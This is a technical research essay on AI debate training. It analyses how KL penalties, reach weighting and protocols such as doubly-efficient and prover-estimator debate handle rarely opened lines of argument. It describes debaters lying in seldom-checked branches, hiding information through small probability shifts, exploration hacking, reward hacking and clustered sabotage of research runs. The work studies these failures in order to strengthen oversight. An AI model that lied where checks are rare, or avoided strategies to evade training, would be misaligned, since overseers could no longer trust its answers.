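Taking the square root of the chi-squared divergence changes the effect on rare branches. The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a policy with chi-squared divergence D from the reference can shift the average of any quantity by at most √D times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the coefficient for the earlier method as σ√(1 − c²), where σ is the standard deviation of the flawed reward and c is its correlation with the true reward, both under the reference policy. The penalty is therefore weaker when the flawed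 reward tracks the true reward more closely.

Suppose Alice can depart only in the rare branch. Her gain from lying is proportional to the branch's reach, but √D is proportional to the square root of that reach. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty outweighs the gain unless the branch occurs in more than 6% of debates. However, if new behaviour in common branches already contributes 0.25 to D, a small addition to D raises √D in proportion to its size. The added penalty and the gain are then both proportional to reach, so reach cancels again and Alice lies 21% of the time. Rare branches therefore get the extra protection only if she changes almost nothing elsewhere.

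Comparing occupancies does discourage Alice from making an unusual branch common. If she enters it five times as often as the reference, the squared term rises 25-fold. But *Correlated Proxies* estimates occupancy with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' samples, and that network would get very few examples from a branch that Bob seldom enters.

### Measuring and suppressing rare outputs

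A designer who can recognise a bad output can look for it directly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when it samples one. As the model improves, it samples fewer bad responses, so these direct corrections become rarer.

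They tested this with a small model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad completion, which usually meant one containing a swear word. Two standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward completions, then lowers the first model's probability of writing them. With RePULSe, the probability of a bad completion kept falling and ended much lower, although every method earned nearly the same average reward and RePULSe made half as many updates.

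This matches what the learning theory predicts for a tabular learner and shows that rare outputs can differ greatly with little effect on average reward. The bad completions were rare because the model seldom chose them, not because an opponent seldom gave it the chance. RePULSe looks for low-reward outputs, which in a debate would be losing arguments. A lie that convinces the judge has a high reward, so the designer would need another way to detect it.

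Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in an evaluation but likely to occur in deployment. They use a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method scores every test prompt by how close the model came to failing, using a measure such as the probability of a harmful response. It then fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts.

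For debate, such a score would be better than counting lies. The designer can read the probability of a dishonest reply from the model even if it never samples one, and a branch's score doesn't shrink when the branch is rarely reached. However, someone still has to put the model in that branch to measure the score.

The forecast fails if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Eleven language models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, were tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

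Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts about 60-fold, while training only to minimise the risk reduced it less than 6-fold. Both reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In a maze with rare traps, the error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training for a higher score. The improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller, with a median of 3.3-fold for the model in the example. The method needs a large pool of training prompts that includes the rare kinds, so it can't correct for a line of argument that nobody collected.

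None of these experiments varies the reach weight while keeping the reward, the reference and the amount of data fixed. Most also train a single agent, so no opponent learns to open or avoid a branch. The password game could be adapted to isolate the weight. Two runs would include a particular challenge in half of all conversations, to give both plenty of data on it. In those conversations, the trainer would multiply both the reward and the penalty by 0.001 in the first run, but only the reward in the second. With the trial example's payoffs, the predicted lying rate is 35.5% in the first run and 1.0% in the second. A third run, in which the challenge actually occurred in only one of every thousand conversations, would show how much of the problem comes from a lack of samples.

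## Debate protocols and debate training: seldom-opened lines of argument

Any single debate leaves most lines of argument unopened. This matters in some protocols, where the opening answer is honest only because of what would happen in a branch that good players never enter.

### A check that is seldom run

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a protocol for long tasks that people could verify only step by step. One of their examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice follows a written plan, which requires her to decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. She claims that the whole procedure answers "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. Each step of the procedure takes one round:

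1. Alice reports a probability for the step's outcome, such as 3/4 that a human rater would call a study flawed.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part, which neither debater can control alone.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, the debate continues as if the study were flawed. Otherwise it continues as if the study were sound.
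4. Bob either lets the debate continue or aborts it because he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob aborts, the verifier checks only the disputed step, by sampling human judgements about it. Bob wins if their average differs from Alice's probability by at least 1/(4d), and otherwise Alice wins. The value d is 150 times K, rounded up, where K measures how strongly errors in single judgements can change the final answer. If Bob never aborts, the outcome of the last step determines the verdict.

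The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task. It is still very large, because with K = 1 the stated formula gives about 20 million. (A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.)

Suppose Alice's claim is false, and the procedure would answer "yes" only 30% of the time. By misreporting one probability, she can raise this to 90% if Bob lets it pass. If he aborts, she almost certainly loses. Misreporting therefore wins with probability 0.9 × (1 − c), where c is Bob's probability of aborting, which is worthwhile only if c is below 2/3. If Bob would abort more often than that, Alice reports honestly. Bob then has no reason to abort, since he would lose the check. The verifier therefore never runs the check, and the correct answer depends on a branch with zero reach.

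In the three-move debate, Alice could deter Bob with a reply that she would never have to give. She can't here, because neither debater speaks after an abort. Bob's threat is also credible, because after a false report he wins almost every time by aborting and only 10% of the time by continuing.

The weak point is Bob's readiness to abort, which training reinforces only when Alice misreports. As she becomes more honest, his abort rate can drift, like the responders' choices in the ultimatum game. If the rate falls below 2/3, misreporting becomes profitable again, and further training may then raise it. In deployment, however, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the protocol without human feedback and trust Alice's output unless Bob aborts.

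A KL penalty on Bob can also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the penalty is full-reach, β is 0.2, and the reference policy aborts after 1% of false reports. Bob then aborts after 48% of them, which is too few to deter Alice. To deter her, the reference policy would have to abort after at least 2.2% of false reports.

The check also misses small errors. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied an Alice who shifts all her probabilities slightly up or down to reveal a hidden fact. For instance, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, her choices might hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Against an honest Bob, shifts below 1/(16d) change her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. With shifts of size Δ over T steps, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the verifier has learned the fact.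 With d at 150 and Δ at 1/(16d), Δ²T reaches 1 after about six million steps.

A full-reach KL penalty would increase with this behaviour even though the check doesn't detect it. When the true probabilities are near one half, the sampled outcomes alone add about 2Δ²T nats to the divergence from an unbiased reference, so the penalty grows at least as fast as this measure of disclosure. Holland and colleagues instead propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds, which catches shifts of at least 1/(d√W). Catching a shift of 1/(16d) therefore requires a W of at least 256, and the verifier has to audit the whole window.

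### Choosing which subclaim to open

In a recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob disputes one of them, and the debate continues within that subclaim until a person can judge it. Alice can exploit this by hiding a flaw where neither debater can find it. For example, she might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but neither can tell which interval contains the factor. Bob has to guess, and he will almost always open an interval where Alice's claim is true.

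In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice chooses the subclaim instead. She splits the claim into q subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to their possible answers. Alice then opens one subclaim and tries to show that his probability for it is too high or too low. This continues for d rounds, and a human judges the last one. In the prime-number example, Bob can give each interval a 1/q chance of containing a factor. Alice then gains little, because she cannot find an interval where his estimate is badly wrong.

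With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, the tree has 100,000 claims at the bottom, and each debate reaches one. In the newer protocol, Alice's own choices make most lines of argument rare, so an own-reach penalty would protect them no better than a full-reach penalty. It would protect them much better in the older protocol, where Bob chooses the subclaim.

Bob's estimates also need to be accurate only on average over the questions that come up in play. In the proof, Alice can gain at most a small amount δ from any simple test of his estimates. If a recognisable kind of subclaim arises with probability r, his average error on that kind of subclaim can still be as large as δ/r, which has the same form as the ε/r bound from the derivation. When δ and r are both 0.001, δ/r is 1, so the guarantee permits any estimate.

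The equilibrium result assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim in her decomposition and that the argument is *stable*. An argument has stability factor s if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × x. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those studies would remove the majority, so the claim that most studies support the drug has a stability factor of 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten steps fails has a factor of 10. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.)

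Stability determines how much rare lines matter. If Bob opened subclaims at random, he would find a single flaw about once in q^d debates, or 100,000 in the example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their protocol needs a number of debates proportional to s^d for a useful training signal. If s is 4, s^d is only 1,024, but if s is 10, it is also 100,000 and the protocol loses its advantage over random opening. The protocol therefore works best for arguments in which no single subclaim matters very much, and even an honest Alice may lose when an argument is unstable.

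The result concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a policy and Bob responds to it. Bob must have a nearly best response to every policy Alice could adopt, including those she never uses. But "nearly best" refers to expected payoff, so the definition barely constrains his estimates in branches that a given policy seldom reaches.

In such an equilibrium, Alice answers fewer than a fraction 5ε of questions wrongly, provided neither player can gain as much as ε/s^(d+1) by deviating. With s = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.02, the error rate is below 10%, but only if neither player can gain as much as about 0.000005. If payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating Alice's average payoff that precisely would take about ten billion debates. The assumptions about stability and answerable subclaims must also hold on all but about five questions in a million.

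A single KL penalty coefficient would suit this reward scheme badly. The available reward grows by a factor of s each round, from 1/s^(d+1) for the opening answer to 1 for the last round. With these numbers, a correct opening answer earns Alice about 0.00024. At β = 0.1, that reward hardly moves her from the reference, even if the reference is wrong. Reducing β to 0.00006 would raise the exponent at the opening to about 4, but a reward difference of 0.01 in the last round would then give an exponent above 160, and the penalty would no longer restrain her there. The designer would therefore have to scale β with the reward in each round.

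### An opponent who never objects

Bob may also never learn a useful objection. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge. In one example, the debaters argue the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, and Alice has two possible arguments. One leads the judge to the correct answer whatever Bob says, while the other lets Bob's reply determine the verdict.

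Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and keeps both until she loses. With probability 1/4, she starts with the wrong answer and the argument that Bob could defeat. If he never objects, she wins every debate and never corrects the answer.

This passive Bob is optimal if we judge him by how many debates he loses in the worst case, because Alice might always have an irrefutable argument, so every policy has the same worst case. *Regret* is a better criterion because it counts only the losses Bob could have avoided. If both debaters minimise worst-case regret in this example, Alice gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average. In another example, debaters who do this can still get half of all questions wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

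Reinforcement learning doesn't optimise for the worst case, and it would reward a successful objection as soon as Bob tried one, so the example is a warning mainly about objections he almost never tries. Even when he tries them, the judge can make mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that k wrong verdicts can multiply the number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge by a factor proportional to k. In a rare line of argument, the debaters may see too few verdicts for correct ones to outweigh an early error.

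### When weighting by reach is enough

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a small fraction of mistakes and relies on continued training to keep that fraction small during deployment. In their example, an AI agent does research in an offline data centre for twelve hours and returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

Reach weighting is appropriate here if the designer cares only about expected harm. The expected harm per debate is

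Σ_s reach of s × lying rate at s × harm from a lie at s.

The KL penalty and the expected number of lies per debate both weight each branch by its probability of being reached. If each lie can cause at most a fixed amount of harm, and people use the system as in training, the expected harm per debate is at most that amount times the expected number of lies. Protecting a rare branch more strongly would prevent few lies and would also keep Alice from learning useful replies there.

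Buhl and colleagues call a deployment low-stakes if the largest loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The developers use debates to evaluate every answer during deployment, and they retrain the system at regular intervals.

The argument fails if rare situations are much more dangerous than common ones. If a lie does 10,000 times as much damage in a branch with a reach of 0.001 as in one that every debate enters, the rare branch contributes ten times as much expected harm at the same lying rate.

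Continued training helps when users start opening a rare line more often, but only after a delay. Suppose the developers retrain after every 1,000 answers, and users suddenly raise the challenge about the table in half of their debates. At a lying rate of 35.5%, Alice tells about 178 lies before the first update. Retraining can then correct mistakes she made from lack of practice, but not lies that the objective rewards.

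Errors can also cluster in a few runs even when the average error rate is low. At an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 research runs of 10,000 actions each could include ten bad actions in every run, or one run in which all 10,000 actions are bad. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging research would take some minimum number of bad actions, and that the agent could not fit that many into a single run. If the minimum is 100, the average error rate supports the second claim only if errors don't cluster. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to coordinate errors between runs, but it doesn't prevent a cluster within one.

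They also propose debating each finished paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. Repetition is less useful when the debaters rarely open the line that would expose a flaw. If Bob opens that line in one debate in a thousand, the chance that he opens it at least once in 100 debates is only 9.5%.

### What training experiments can detect

In the two 2026 training experiments discussed earlier, Kenton and colleagues' debaters learned to exploit the judge, while Guan and Hou's KL-penalised debater learned too little for the experiment to test whether a penalty restrains a debater that is skilled at lying.

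Buhl and colleagues reviewed the evidence available in 2025, including a 2024 experiment by Arnesen, Rein and Michael that trained debaters by self-play. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this result had not carried over to settings where the debaters had little or no extra information. Most of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, and simple protocols with little recursion.

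Judge accuracy, like the win rate, is an average over debates, so rare lines have little effect on it. Simple protocols also produce fewer very rare lines. With ten options at each level, an average line has a reach of 0.01 after two levels and 0.00001 after five. An experiment on rare branches would need to report Alice's lying rate, the local KL, and how often Bob opened the line, for each line separately.

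### Opening rare lines on purpose

The judge could sometimes choose a line at random and make Bob open it. This ensures that no listed line is off-path and gives Alice more practice in each one. But if the judge does this in 10% of debates and chooses evenly among 100 lines, it adds only 0.001 to each line's reach.

Random opening keeps the full-reach weighting, because a forced debate counts towards both Alice's payoff and her penalty. Her soft-optimal lying rate therefore stays at 35.5% if the histories behind the challenge keep the same proportions, but forced challenges can change those proportions. In the trial example, Bob has found a real error in 40% of his challenges. If he always challenges when he finds one, and the judge also forces a challenge in 1% of the debates in which Alice cites the table, the share of challenges based on a real error falls to about 13%. If the lie wins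 82.5% of the time when Bob has found a real error and 95% of the time otherwise, Alice's lying rate rises to 43%. To avoid this increase, the judge would need to force challenges that are likely to have some basis, instead of choosing purely at random.

Starting some training debates at the rare position gives the designer more control. The payoff and the penalty both count in full there, which approximates the conditional per-decision penalty. Later decisions still count in proportion to how often play reaches them from that position. If one debate in a hundred starts at the challenge about the table, the correction that took 82,000 updates takes about 7,500. Alice still settles at 35.5%, so this method speeds up learning without making her final policy more honest. The designer also has to find the positions in advance and recreate hidden information, such as Bob's private reasoning, in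 realistic proportions.

In the cross-examination protocol, the designer could use the same method to keep Bob ready to abort, by inserting false reports into some debates after Alice has stopped making them. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. This helps him respond to her current policy but gives him no practice against false claims she no longer makes.

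An audit can measure Alice's replies in a branch without training on them. If she answers the challenge honestly in 100 separate trials, the designer can be 95% confident that she lies there less than 3% of the time. It would take about 100,000 ordinary debates to get 100 replies to the challenge. This test requires someone who can recognise a lie, but the designer can measure her local KL without judging whether her replies are true.

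The designer could also add the KL from audited replies to the training penalty without adding any payoff. This moves the objective from full-reach weighting towards the summed unweighted penalty. If one training debate in a hundred audits the reply about the table, Alice's lying rate falls from 35.5% to 1.4%. If the same number of audits covers 100 lines, the rate falls only to 28%. Stronger protection requires more audits or fewer audited lines, and it also suppresses new honest replies, as any unweighted penalty does.

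To find lines worth auditing, the designer could hold Alice's policy fixed and keep training Bob against her. Buhl and colleagues suggest this as a test for *exploration hacking*, in which a debater avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But Bob is rewarded for finding lines where Alice loses, so he has little reason to steer toward her lie about the table, which wins 90% of the time. To find successful lies, the designer would have to reward him for her departures from the reference, for instance by crediting her KL penalty to him, as in regularized Nash dynamics.
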